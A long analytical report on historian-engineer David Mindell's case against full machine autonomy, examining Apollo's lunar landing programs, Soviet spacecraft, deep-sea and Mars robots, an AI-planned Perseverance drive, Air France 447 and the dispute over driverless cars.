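# David Mindell's argument against full machine autonomy

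## David Mindell's career and his case against full autonomy

David A. Mindell is a historian of technology and an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he draws on robots used in the deep sea, aviation, war and space to argue that machines do useful work only under some form of human direction, and that the best of them share control with people. Automation here means a machine doing part of a task that a person did or could do. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its actions for some time in response to its surroundings, without step-by-step commands. Mindell objects to neither, and has helped to build autonomous aircraft. But he calls full autonomy, the idea of a machine that operates entirely on its own, a myth.

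In the summer of 1988, with new Yale degrees in electrical engineering and literature, Mindell went to the Deep Submergence Laboratory of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to look for a job, as he recalled in a 2015 talk at Google. The laboratory hired him as a junior engineer, and he worked on Jason, a robot that a crew on a ship steered across the sea floor through a fibre-optic cable. He finished a doctorate in the history of technology at MIT in 1996 and joined the faculty the same year, according to MIT AeroAstro's faculty page, *David Mindell*. He is now professor of both the history of engineering and aeronautics and astronautics. In 2019 he told MIT News that nobody else at MIT held a joint appointment in engineering and the humanities. MIT STS's *David A. Mindell* lists more than 25 oceanographic expeditions and 34 patents. He is also a pilot with over 1,000 flying hours and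 a co-founder of Humatics, which sells navigation systems for machines that work near people. His argument has the strength of drawing partly on machines he has built and flown, but he also has a business interest in the kind of robotics he recommends.

### The earlier histories

In a 2024 talk, *Lessons from the Lunar Society*, Mindell said he has always chosen big topics that people thought they knew everything about, partly because mythology interests him and partly because his training in literature drew him to big narratives.

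One of these was the USS *Monitor*, the ironclad warship of the American Civil War. *War, Technology, and Experience aboard the USS Monitor* (2000), later reissued as *Iron Coffin*, is about living and fighting inside a machine. In *Human and Machine in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a chapter for a NASA volume, Mindell writes that the crew trusted the armour but felt that the machinery took away some of the glory and heroism of what they did. The machinery had changed what their work meant without replacing them, and Mindell later found the same worry among test pilots and astronauts.

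*Between Human and Machine* (2002) covers control engineering in the first half of the twentieth century, before the mathematician Norbert Wiener made "cybernetics" the name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which something measures the gap between a machine's actual and desired states and acts to close it. A thermostat does this, and engineers came to see that a human operator does too. Mindell's best illustration is instrument flying. A pilot who loses sight of the horizon in cloud can no longer keep the aircraft level, because the loop is broken. Gyroscopic instruments restored the loop by supplying a substitute horizon. A machine could also close the loop, and Mindell says it was no coincidence that automatic pilots arrived in the same period. Some pilots resented the decline of "seat of the pants" flying, but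 then found that the instruments brought them new prestige and long commercial routes in bad weather. Mindell's later argument builds on the idea that a person and a device can often fill the same place in a loop, so engineers have a choice about where to put the person.

### What Armstrong did

In *Digital Apollo* (2008), Mindell examines that choice in the Moon landings. In a set of NASA slides, *Apollo Lunar Landing Experience Report*, Eppler (2023) calls the book the best source on Apollo's human-machine interface.

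When the project began, the astronauts' role was still undecided. Test pilots had watched the Air Force build unmanned missiles, and they wanted a place at the controls. Neil Armstrong and colleagues ran simulations to show that a pilot could steer a multistage rocket by hand from the launchpad. In the end, computers flew the launch, the trip to the Moon, the entry into lunar orbit, the return and the re-entry. The crew flew only the docking and landing, both with a computer. That computer came from MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, whose engineers had built missile guidance systems but had never designed a computer with a user interface. According to Mindell, they first imagined two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home.

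The lunar module descended under a series of numbered programs. Program 63 braked it from orbital speed. Program 64, starting at about 7,400 feet, tipped it forward so that the crew could see the ground, and gave Armstrong a number to match against a scale on his window, which showed him where the computer was taking them. For the final stretch the commander had three options, which Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, sets out:

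| Program | What the pilot did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Nothing | Cancelled sideways and forward motion and lowered the craft at 3 feet per second |
| 66 | Tilted the craft with a joystick and set the rate of descent with a switch | Ran the throttle to hold that rate |
| 67 | Everything, including the throttle | No automatic guidance of the landing |

On Apollo 11, a string of alarms warning that the computer had more work than it had time for kept Armstrong's attention inside the cockpit for much of Program 64. He could not study the ground until the craft was below 2,000 feet, when he saw that it was heading for a boulder field around a crater some 165 metres wide. Eyles (2004), one of the programmers, gives the timings in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. At 650 feet Armstrong moved the autopilot switch from automatic to "attitude hold". Pushing the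 joystick now set how fast the craft rotated, and when he let go, the autopilot stopped the rotation and held the new angle. Twelve seconds later, at 430 feet, he flicked a second switch and entered Program 66. Each further flick changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match.

He then brought the craft nearly upright, so that it stopped braking and coasted over the crater. Its forward speed there was 50 to 60 feet per second, according to the annotated transcript in *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995). Once past it, he tilted the craft back to slow down, and landed a little over two minutes after entering Program 66, with about 45 seconds of fuel left.

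According to Mindell, Armstrong landed by moving the computer to a different but still fairly high level of automation, not by switching it off and flying by hand, as in the popular version. His joystick fed a program, which fired the thrusters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101* adds that no astronaut who tried it in the simulator could control those thrusters without the computer. According to Eyles's account for MIT News, Armstrong also reduced the load on the computer when he took over part of the work, and the alarms then stopped.

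The other landings are stronger evidence than this one episode. All six landings used Program 66. NASA gave up on Program 67 before Apollo 11 flew because simulations showed that it overloaded the pilot, and programmers eventually deleted Program 65 because no commander used it and they needed the memory. Ragsdale thinks that Apollo 11 would probably have crashed under Program 65, because the computer's estimate of its position was about four miles off. The word "probably" is warranted, because one contributor to Jones's transcript reports a later analysis that put the computer's true target more than 500 feet from where Armstrong believed it was taking him.

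I think most readers who look at how the Apollo case came about would say it proves less about machines in general than it seems to. President Kennedy had set the goal of sending a man to the Moon, which, as Mindell himself points out, a fully automated system could not meet by definition. The commanders who preferred Program 66 were pilots, whose profession had spent a decade defending its place in the cockpit. The computer also had no sensor that could detect a boulder, and Ragsdale warns that many of the problems in these landings came from limits of 1960s computing that no longer apply. Apollo does show that shared control worked better than either full automation or full manual control with the equipment of 1969.

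### The Soviet comparison

Mindell draws his larger conclusion from comparing Apollo with its Soviet rival. He told the Google audience that Soviet spacecraft ran on analog computers, were very highly automated and left their crews little discretion. The historian Slava Gerovitch, who worked with Mindell on the history of the Apollo computer, gives details in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. The control panel of Vostok, the first Soviet piloted craft, had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while the American Mercury had 56 switches and 76 indicators. In an emergency, a cosmonaut could control only two things by hand, the craft's orientation and the rocket that brought it down. For Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, the designers put a digital lock on the manual steering and left the combination on board in a sealed envelope. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training,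 complained in his diary in 1968 that the designers had "over-automated" their craft and had fallen two or three years behind as a result.

Although Apollo had the more advanced computer, its landing was less automated. Mindell infers that the better computing was used to give the crew finer control. He told MIT News, in *Robots and us* (2015), that the digital computer "allowed them to make a less automated spacecraft".

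Good computers leave designers free to include people or leave them out. Mercury gave its astronauts many more manual functions than Vostok did, years before the Apollo computer flew, so that computer can't explain the difference. Soviet designers attributed it to weight. Their rocket could lift a 4.5-ton craft, compared with at most 1.8 tons for the Americans, so they had room for spare sets of automatic equipment. Gerovitch finds this explanation too simple, like the others offered, and traces the outcome to arguments among engineers, pilots, doctors and officials. The Soviet approach also changed over time. The planned Soviet lunar lander was to come down automatically, but the cosmonaut could choose the landing site. Its automatic system worked perfectly in three uncrewed tests in Earth orbit.

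### The perfect five

To generalise from Apollo, Mindell borrows a scale of automation from the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from level 1, fully manual, to level 10, fully automatic. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Program 67 would sit near the bottom, Program 66 somewhere in the middle and Program 65 at the top. Mindell calls the middle region the "perfect five", where a person is in charge, can see what the automation is doing, has reason to trust it, and can move the system up or down the scale as the situation requires.

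Mindell holds that a five on a ten-point scale of autonomy is harder to build than a ten, and more rewarding both socially and financially. The claim about difficulty is plausible because a five, unlike a ten, needs a handoff, in which control passes between machine and person during operation, and a display that a frightened person can read in two seconds.

The number itself is less well supported, and it seems better to read the perfect five as an aim for designers than as a measurement. Program 66 gave the computer control of the throttle and the pilot control of the tilt, and it is not obvious what single level of automation that amounts to. Gerovitch ends his Soviet study by denying that a human-machine system is a point on a line between manual and automatic. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that such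 scales help anyone design highly automated systems. Parts of the idea can still be tested by experiment. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored various levels in a dynamic control task, with intermediate ones as a possible way of keeping the operator involved.

Apollo also fits the part of the definition about moving between levels less well than Mindell's account suggests. On Apollo 11, a commander who had chosen Program 66 could not return to Program 65. MIT later wrote a version that let the pilot switch back and forth between manual and automatic control of sideways motion. This version came closer to a perfect five than anything else in the programme, but no commander tried it, and they all flew as Armstrong had. Moving between levels can also be dangerous. On the third Space Shuttle flight, the automatic landing system flew the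 craft down to about 125 feet, and Ragsdale reports that a severe oscillation followed when the crew took manual control.

### Three myths

Mindell sets his view against three myths, which he read out from the book's first chapter in the Google talk.

Mindell sees no evidence for the myth of linear progress, the idea that machines naturally develop in one fixed order, "from direct human involvement to remote presence", and end up as robots that need no people. Apollo moved the other way, from an imagined design with two buttons to a cockpit full of controls. Mindell's example of someone who believes the myth is Peter Singer, the political scientist who wrote *Wired for War* and who describes both policymakers and technology as pushing people out of the loop.

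The myth of replacement is that "machines take over human jobs one for one". Mindell says automation more often changes the task, and may make it more complex or shift the workload elsewhere. This was a standard finding well before he wrote. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, state that automation changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands on the operator.

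Mindell argues against the myth of full autonomy, the idea that "robots today and in the future should operate entirely on their own". He grants that machines act on their own for certain periods. But he says that a machine with no human direction at all would be useless, and that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" around it, the planning, supervision and use that make it worth having.

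Mindell would replace the question "manned or unmanned?" with questions about where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when they are doing it. These are good questions even if his thesis is wrong, because anyone can ask them about a machine without first agreeing that a person should be in it.

### Three kinds of human control

"Human direction" covers at least three different things in Mindell's examples, and his thesis is much stronger for some than for others. The division that follows is this report's own analysis of his claim.

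People exercise *direction in advance* when they design a machine, program it and set its goals before it runs. They exercise *supervision in operation* when they watch or assist the machine while it runs, often from a distance. A person has *on-the-spot control* when they are in or beside the machine and can take over at once. Apollo 11 had all three. Allan Klumpp at MIT had devised the guidance equations for the landing. In Houston, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had to decide whether the alarms required an abort, and said "go". Armstrong had the joystick. The programmers in Cambridge, who had written the code, listened over a loudspeaker, but events moved too fast for them to help.

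People direct every machine in advance, even a thermostat or a landmine. If Program 65 had flown Armstrong into the boulders, people would have directed that too. The claim would still hold if a robot ran for a century with nobody near it, so the claim doesn't help an engineer decide whether to put a pilot in the cockpit. Mindell is open to this objection because he counts programming, which he describes as placing human intention and human views of the world in software that runs later. If programming is enough for a wrapper, then the claim that one can "always" find a wrapper is trivially true.

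Mindell says that when a computer stops a person from doing something dangerous, the judgement of what is dangerous has passed from the person on the scene to a group who sat around a table six months earlier. This helps identify who decided what, but it does not show that the group decided badly. Mindell concedes that its members were probably less tired and had more time to think.

The claims that the other two kinds of control are necessary could turn out to be false. Supervision in operation would be unnecessary if machines with nobody watching or on call did useful work for long periods, in changing conditions, as well as supervised machines do. The need for on-the-spot control would be easier to disprove, because machines with nobody in or beside them would only have to perform as well as machines with a pilot or driver ready to take over. If a craft did so with no one aboard but people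 supervising it from a control room, that would count against the need for on-the-spot control but not against the need for supervision.

Supervision also varies in degree. A machine has a human wrapper whether one person watches it all day or one person watches a thousand such machines and steps in once a month, but the second arrangement is close to the full autonomy that Mindell calls a myth. A defender of his thesis should say in advance how little supervision still counts as a wrapper.

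Mindell accepts that evidence could go against him. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he told MIT News, and he cited forty years of examples. When a member of the Google audience asked whether the perfect five would still apply in twenty years, he said he thought so, because systems with lives at stake had kept ending up there for half a century, but added that he could be wrong. Events over those twenty years could prove him wrong about supervision and on-the-spot control, but not about direction in advance.

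## How automation moves human work in the deep sea, on Mars and in industry

When Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory in 1988, he and his colleagues believed that ocean exploration was moving from crewed vehicles to remote and then autonomous ones. He later called that idea the myth of linear progress. Mindell told his Google audience that there was great tension at Woods Hole between the people who operated Alvin, a three-person submarine, and those who thought the future belonged to remote robots.

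Deep-sea vehicles did not develop in the expected order. An uncrewed camera sled, towed by a ship, found the wreck of the Titanic in 1985. A year later Woods Hole returned with the crewed submersible Alvin and sent Jason Junior, a small robot tethered to it, down the Titanic's grand staircase. By 2015 engineers had upgraded Alvin with software first written for autonomous vehicles, and Woods Hole also had hybrid robots that ran sometimes by remote control and sometimes on their own.

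### Jason's control room

Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, hesitates to call Jason a robot. Jason had little more computing power than it needed to switch its lights and instruments on and off and run its thrusters. Even when it held a constant depth "automatically", the feedback loop ran up the cable and through a computer on the ship.

The team worked in a darkened van on the ship's deck. A pilot steered, an engineer watched the vehicle's systems and the cable winch, and a navigator could move the ship itself a few metres with one click. A data logger changed the videotapes. The chief scientist sat behind the pilot and directed the dive, and the van had room for ten or twenty others. Alvin carried only a pilot and two passengers, so taking people out of the vehicle let many more take part in the dive. Mindell thinks the group's constant talk about the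 pictures did more than the picture quality to make them feel present on the sea floor. He writes that if someone bumped your chair, you could believe for a moment that the robot had hit a rock.

Jason is a clear case of human work moving somewhere else. It is a poor test of autonomy, because it had almost none.

### Kinsey's wandering vehicle

Untethered vehicles are a better test of Mindell's argument. Typically, one leaves the ship in the morning, follows programmed lines over the sea floor to map it, and returns a day or two later to recharge and deliver its data. Later models could also exchange sound signals with the ship. Mindell stresses that this autonomy has a time limit and that people begin and end every trip. But on the simplest trips, people direct the vehicle almost entirely in advance, and they would have that kind of control over any machine.

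James Kinsey, an engineer who came to the laboratory twenty years after Mindell, wanted to make the vehicles more autonomous. He built probabilistic models of how plumes of water from hydrothermal vents spread through the ocean, so that a vehicle could detect a faint trace and follow it down to the vent. Over time he decided that he had been working on the wrong aspects of autonomy.

Part of the trouble was that explorers often can't define their task beforehand, and a program written on shore contains assumptions that may fail when the vehicle meets something new. The crew also couldn't interpret what the vehicle was doing. If it suddenly wandered off to the southwest, Kinsey asked, "Is that a malfunction, or is it a part of the decision tree?" A crew that can't tell doesn't know whether to wait or to call back a very expensive machine.

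Better software would reduce the first problem but might worsen the second, since a vehicle with more options can surprise its owners in more ways. A short message explaining each change of course would help, as far as the narrow acoustic link allowed. Kinsey's change of mind is one engineer's testimony, retold by an author who agrees with him, and nobody in the story tested a plume-following vehicle against a simpler one. His account explains why a sensible engineer limited autonomy at that time, but it's weak evidence that engineers will always have to.

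### Driving on Mars

A radio signal can take twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. Human planners have worked around this delay for 28 years, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rovers. They study the terrain, plot a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, send it to the rover, and find out later how the drive went.

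Mindell says that rover scientists still come to feel present in the Martian landscape, which they explore together on large paper maps as much as on screens. The rovers, he told the Google audience, "are not doing any geology on their own". In *Voyages of Scientific Discovery with the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Clancey (2012) calls them "programmed robotic laboratories". The phrase fits Mindell's view because people choose the question a laboratory investigates and decide what the answer means. Scientists still chose Perseverance's destinations in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025).

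On Mars, automation has changed driving much more than geology. Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers whose teams Mindell discusses, drove themselves for about five per cent of their distance, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has driven itself for more than 90 per cent. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance became the vehicle that has driven farthest on another world. It took five and a half years to pass Opportunity's total of 45.16 kilometres, which Opportunity had taken almost fifteen years to reach.

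*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the rover at JPL, gives the 90 per cent figure in its text. But its breakdown by driving mode shows Perseverance finding its own way around hazards for 75 per cent of the distance and following the path sent from Earth for 23 per cent. Both 75 and 90 per cent are far above five per cent, but the higher figure may include stretches where the rover analysed the ground without using the result to steer.

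Engineers have extended autonomy on Mars, which counts against Mindell's claim to the Google audience that "from the deep ocean to the outer planets, we have reined in the autonomy" once machines left the laboratory. Perseverance landed with software that would not let it drive itself up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, and in the spring of 2024 steep and rocky ground stopped it from driving itself for two months. In response, the engineers ran simulations, raised the limits and rewrote some of the software. Later that year they had the rover attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees under its own navigation.

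Mindell's claim that automation moves human work has held up better. Planners mark zones that the rover must keep out of. On its longest daily drive, 411.7 metres in June 2025, it drove itself for all but about 8 metres, but people had worked out how soon its motors would be warm enough to start and how late it could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras. When the software that measures the rover's movement from pictures failed on a stretch of featureless ground, planners switched off the usual safety stop and wrote a looser check, which had to succeed only once every 20 metres. The team that does this work has had up to 60 engineers, and it lost 25 people in little more than a year. Maimone and colleagues attribute the losses to layoffs, budget cuts, a change in the rules on working from home, and moves to other jobs or to study, and do not list automation as a cause.

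### The drives that an AI model planned

In December 2025 an AI model took over some of the planning on Earth for the Perseverance rover. JPL engineers had Claude, a model made by Anthropic, set the rover's waypoints, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along the resulting routes. JPL says Claude set the waypoints "without the input of human route planners".

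That claim is too strong, judging by Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The engineers first gave the model data and experience gathered over years of driving. Claude studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Claude had not seen those pictures, although JPL states that it used the same imagery as human planners.

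So Claude drew the routes, and people prepared the material, corrected the result and decided to send it. People were still in control, but a machine had done part of the work that control involves. Mindell describes programming as human intention placed in software to run later, which does not quite cover a program that another program wrote.

The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time they spend planning routes. The estimate is based on two drives and was published by Anthropic, which sells the model. If the engineers are right, only some of the work removed from planning will move into preparation and checking. Anthropic expects the team to use the spare time for more drives and science, but JPL could instead run the same number of drives with fewer planners. Budget cuts had already kept it from replacing more than 40 per cent of the staff the team lost.

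### The AACUS helicopter and Humatics

Mindell had a chance to apply Kinsey's lesson when he worked with the company Aurora Flight Sciences on AACUS, a US Office of Naval Research programme. Its aim was to build a full-size helicopter that could deliver cargo to remote places without risking a pilot. A laser scanner would let the helicopter find its own landing place. The Navy also required that a Marine on the ground who was not a pilot be able to work with it after 15 minutes of training.

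The team asked Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan what they thought of such a helicopter, and the Marines were horrified. They did not want a ten-ton aircraft coming at them at 100 knots with nobody aboard. They said that even friendly unmanned aircraft were frightening in a combat zone, because nobody on the ground knew what the aircraft were doing.

The engineers therefore began with what the Marine needed to understand. They built the helicopter's behaviour around a state machine, a list of the conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. They kept the states few and simple, and used the same model to generate the Marine's display and the program that ran the mission. The helicopter could propose a landing place, and the Marine had about a minute to accept it or tell the helicopter to circle, pick another place or go away. Complicated algorithms ran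 inside each state, but the Marine didn't have to understand them.

Mindell argues that a good display can't make up for a machine's unpredictable behavior, so designers have to make the machine itself predictable. This is persuasive, and a predictable machine would have helped Kinsey, whose crew only needed to know whether their vehicle was searching or broken. The evidence is weaker than the argument. The helicopter beat Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2014 fly-off, but the win doesn't show which design feature was responsible, and Mindell is describing his own team's work. The Marine could refuse a landing but couldn't fly the aircraft, and so had much less on-the-spot control than Armstrong.

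Humatics grew out of AACUS and a second project, for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on a robot that would help a pilot from the co-pilot's seat. Mindell aimed to bring that work to robotics in general, and he said that robots would need new kinds of sensors to work close to people. But the success or failure of the company's navigation systems would provide little evidence for or against his thesis, because an unsupervised robot needs to know exactly where people are as much as a supervised one does.

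### From robots to jobs

From 2018 Mindell led MIT's task force on the Work of the Future with the labour economist David Autor and the policy expert Liz Reynolds. In his 2024 talk, he said he was shocked that the economists began by asking, "What is the future going to do to us?" He wanted to ask how people could make the future they wanted. The task force's final report came out in 2020, five years before Claude planned a rover's route. It concluded that technology was replacing some work and creating other work, without eliminating work altogether. It also found that rising productivity had not brought broad gains in income, which it attributed more to institutions and policy than to machines.

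*The New Lunar Society* (2025) turns to the people who make and repair things. Its model is a dining club in eighteenth-century Birmingham whose members included James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton. Mindell argues that American companies have pursued product innovation (new things to sell) and neglected process innovation (better ways of making them). American Affairs' *It's So Over, We're So Back* gives his example of a company that learns how to make good car batteries by making cheap phone batteries. People also learn by maintaining machines, and Watt kept improving his engine because he kept looking after it.

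If people learn how to improve a machine by running it, a company that removes them loses a source of improvements. Perseverance's engineers widened the rover's limits only after watching it struggle with real slopes. Mindell also criticizes Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small operation. He argues that workers in real pin factories performed several. A machine that takes over one operation leaves such a worker with the others.

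The reviewers liked the history better than the programme. Wenaas (2026), in *Book Review*, found it "utopian at best" to describe a new industrialism without dealing with policy or costs, and noted that a 2013 essay collection, *Remaking America*, had already presented most of the ideas along with a policy blueprint. Mindell had said in his talk that he wanted to discuss such futures without being utopian. American Affairs praised him for wanting technology that enables people rather than eliminating them, but thought his attacks on venture capital could drive away useful partners. Wenaas's complaint is the more serious, because a historian can show that companies can keep people and skill at the centre of production, but whether they will depends partly on the cost.

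### What would count as replacement

Even if Mindell is right that machines do not take over jobs "one for one", people can still lose work to them. A model that halved the planning time at JPL would not take over any single planner's job, but each drive would need fewer hours of human work. The 90 per cent figure for Perseverance's driving doesn't help settle this, because it measures a share of the task rather than how many people still have work.

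Counting layoffs would not settle it either, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses the people they never hired. Work can also move within an economy without the people who used to do it moving too, since few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians.

A fair test of whether machines replace people would count everyone whose work supports the machine, including those who build, train, check and repair it, before and after the change. If the same output, at the same quality, took far fewer total hours of human work for years, without the employer hiring people back, that would be real replacement. It would not have to be "one for one", and Mindell's use of that phrase makes the myth of replacement too easy to refute. If five people supervise machines that do what fifty people did, he can truthfully say that automation changed the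 work and that humans remain essential, even though forty-five people have lost their jobs.

### Earlier research and later influence

Much of this argument is older than Mindell's book, as he acknowledges. He credits human-factors researchers with the finding that automation rarely just mechanises a task. He also quotes a 2012 US Defense Department report that calls all autonomous systems "joint human machine cognitive systems". His own contribution is mainly the histories, which follow the same problem through several professions and describe how the work felt to the people doing it.

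The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reached a similar position in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). Mindell places the best systems in the middle of a single line from manual to automatic, whereas Shneiderman treats human control and automation as two separate scales, so a designer can aim for a lot of both. Armstrong's use of Program 66 fits Shneiderman's scheme more easily than Mindell's, because Armstrong and the computer were both doing a great deal. Shneiderman may not have taken the idea from Mindell, since both could have found it in the same earlier research.

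Clearer traces of Mindell's influence are modest. One is Eppler's praise for *Digital Apollo* in the NASA slides. Mindell also says that historical approaches like his informed recent US industrial policy, and that Reynolds went from the task force to the White House to help put the bills together, but that is his own account. He claimed less influence among robot builders. When an interviewer in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) asked how engineers were receiving his view, he answered that one still heard researchers describe full autonomy as the only way to go.

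## Shared control in airliners and the dispute over driverless cars

Mindell's case rests partly on airliners, where pilots and computers have shared the flying for decades. He told MIT News in 2015 that commercial aviation is "incredibly safe", partly because airliners have so many technical systems. But he added that all those systems are imperfect and that "the people are the glue that hold the system together". Pilots constantly make small corrections, catch mistakes and correct air traffic controllers.

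That record shows that shared control can be very safe, but not that it is safer than flying without pilots, because no airline carries passengers that way.

### Landing in fog

Many airliners can land automatically. Yet Mindell told his Google audience that some airlines were moving away from automatic landing by 2015 because it is a "fairly brittle, kind of high stress situation". They preferred head-up displays, which project flight information onto glass in front of the pilot. One symbol shows where the aircraft is heading and another shows where it should head. Both lie over the runway, or over the place where it will appear once the fog clears. The pilot steers to match the symbols, using the same procedure in all weather.

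The Space Shuttle had both methods. Its automatic landing system worked out the guidance, which the commander saw as symbols on a head-up display while flying the craft down with a joystick. The automatic system never made a touchdown, but it flew most of the approach on the third flight, contrary to Mindell's statement that it was never used.

A pilot who follows symbols from a computer is exercising less judgement than it may appear, but stays in practice and is already flying if something goes wrong. The head-up display therefore works largely by avoiding a handoff, which makes it odd support for a system whose level of automation people can raise or lower. Mindell also gave no accident figures for the two methods, so his example shows what some airlines preferred but not which method is safer.

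### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Mindell calls it "the classic hand off tragedy".

Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they seldom did. In the thin air there, the margin between flying too fast and flying too slowly to stay up is small. The aircraft stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. Every beginner learns not to pull the stick back in a stall, but one pilot pulled back while the other pushed forward. The two sticks on an Airbus are not linked, so neither man could feel what the other was doing, and the computers added their movements together.

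Mindell blamed the design of the handoff first. He said the aircraft "just checked out" when it could have kept flying. Drone programmers know that software can hold an aircraft steady for quite a while without pitot tubes, using an internal model of how it flies, or take it down to a safe altitude while the crew work out what has happened. He also thought airliners' displays were poor by modern standards, and that manufacturers designed them as much to shift liability as to explain what the system was doing. Lastly, he blamed the pilots' manual skill, which had clearly declined.

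Mindell overstated one detail when he said that the aircraft gave up fly-by-wire (control through computers) altogether. The computers still carried the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, but they dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. If anything, this helps his case, since the pilots were flying an aircraft whose control rules had just changed. He has asked many airline pilots whether they have ever wondered "what's it doing now?", and every one said yes. One of them joked that only newcomers ask, because experienced pilots say "oh it does that sometimes".

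Mindell's diagnosis is convincing, but it doesn't clearly favour keeping people in control. His first remedy is more automation, and a drone with the software he describes might have flown through the ice with nobody aboard. Someone who wanted to remove the pilots could therefore cite the same crash. The crash does show the danger of a machine that does nearly all the flying and then stops without warning.

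### The case against driverless cars

In 2015 Google was developing a car with no driver at all, and Mindell thought it was making a mistake. His argument, put together from his interviews that autumn, runs roughly as follows:

1. In the sea, in space and in the air, engineers have promised full automation for forty years, and the best machines have kept a person in control.
2. Drivers see things on the road that designers can't foresee.
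3. When millions of cars run the same software, even a minute flaw can kill thousands of people.
4. So fully driverless cars will stay in niches, and most successful cars will keep the driver involved.

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that the niches he meant were Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for the elderly, where conditions are well controlled and change little. When the interviewer raised the supposed safety benefits, he asked, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" He also doubted that people would hand something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

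Nobody could answer the challenge in 2015, but nobody had shown that such a car was impossible either. The second and third premises are true but incomplete. WBUR's *Why The Future Of Driverless Cars Is Not So Driverless* (2015) reports Mindell's view that humans are better at correcting mistakes than most people realise. But humans also make the mistakes, and flaws such as tiredness and drinking recur across millions of cars. A company can correct its software in every car at once, which nobody can do with drivers.

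Mindell did not object to the technology itself, and was happy for it to let drivers text or to relieve them in traffic jams. At Google, he pointed out that a car that never hits anything need not be autonomous, because it could leave the driving to a person and step in only to prevent a collision. His own Volvo already braked by itself if he was about to run into the car in front. This is his best argument about cars, because such a car offers much of the promised safety without removing the driver.

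Mindell took encouragement from the car industry, quoting a BMW chief who said the company would be crazy to cut drivers out when people buy its cars because they like driving. Nautilus gives a less flattering reason why carmakers preferred to add automation step by step. This approach kept them in control of the industry, while a driverless car needed expertise in artificial intelligence that Google had and they lacked.

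### Drivers who stop watching

The main objection to Mindell's plan is that a driver with little to do stops paying attention. Systems that steer and brake but need a driver ready to take over at all times are now widely available. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, supervising these systems is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and many drivers trust them too much. If so, partial automation may be worse for a car than either full automation or none. IIHS does not say how many crashes this causes, so the objection does not establish how large the danger is.

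Google wanted a car that needed no driver. Chris Urmson, who led the project, told an audience that the steering wheel and pedals in a prototype were for test drivers and could be removed. According to 99% Invisible, the final design would give passengers one button to make the car pull over and another to stop it in an emergency. Mindell had said it was very hard to picture a fully autonomous car without a red stop button, so he and Google already agreed on that feature, but they disagreed about whether a passenger should ever have to drive.

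Google's project became Waymo, whose co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, still rejects the idea of a sliding scale. "Either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't," he told The Michigan Engineer (2025), and called everything else nuance.

Mindell's forty years of examples may also be a poor guide to cars. Astronauts and airline pilots are carefully chosen and highly trained, and often have time to think. Mindell himself told the Google audience that he can fly long distances with his arms folded because things change slowly in the air, whereas in a car something may run out in front of him at any moment. A driver who has been texting would have perhaps a second or two to take over. Driving to an address is also a better-defined task than exploring the sea floor, and cars repeat it so often that engineers can learn from millions of similar trips.

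When a member of that audience asked how to keep pilots aware of what was happening before a handoff, Mindell agreed that the issue was "absolutely essential". He said that some systems handle it well and that engineers should focus on improving it. He also accepted that drivers, like pilots, lose skills they don't practise. His reply is reasonable, but it has not yet been confirmed in cars. IIHS describes cars that can drive without constant supervision but may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. These are the clearest case of a handoff, and in 2026 they were still very rare.

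### How readers took the book

The press liked *Our Robots, Ourselves*. MIT News collected some of the praise, though a university is bound to choose favourable reviews of its own professor's book. The Financial Times reviewer found its perspective "altogether refreshing", and Wendell Wallach, in The Washington Post, thought it clearly showed that people and robots could complement each other. Ian Bogost, a media scholar at Georgia Tech, called it "lucid" and "hype-free".

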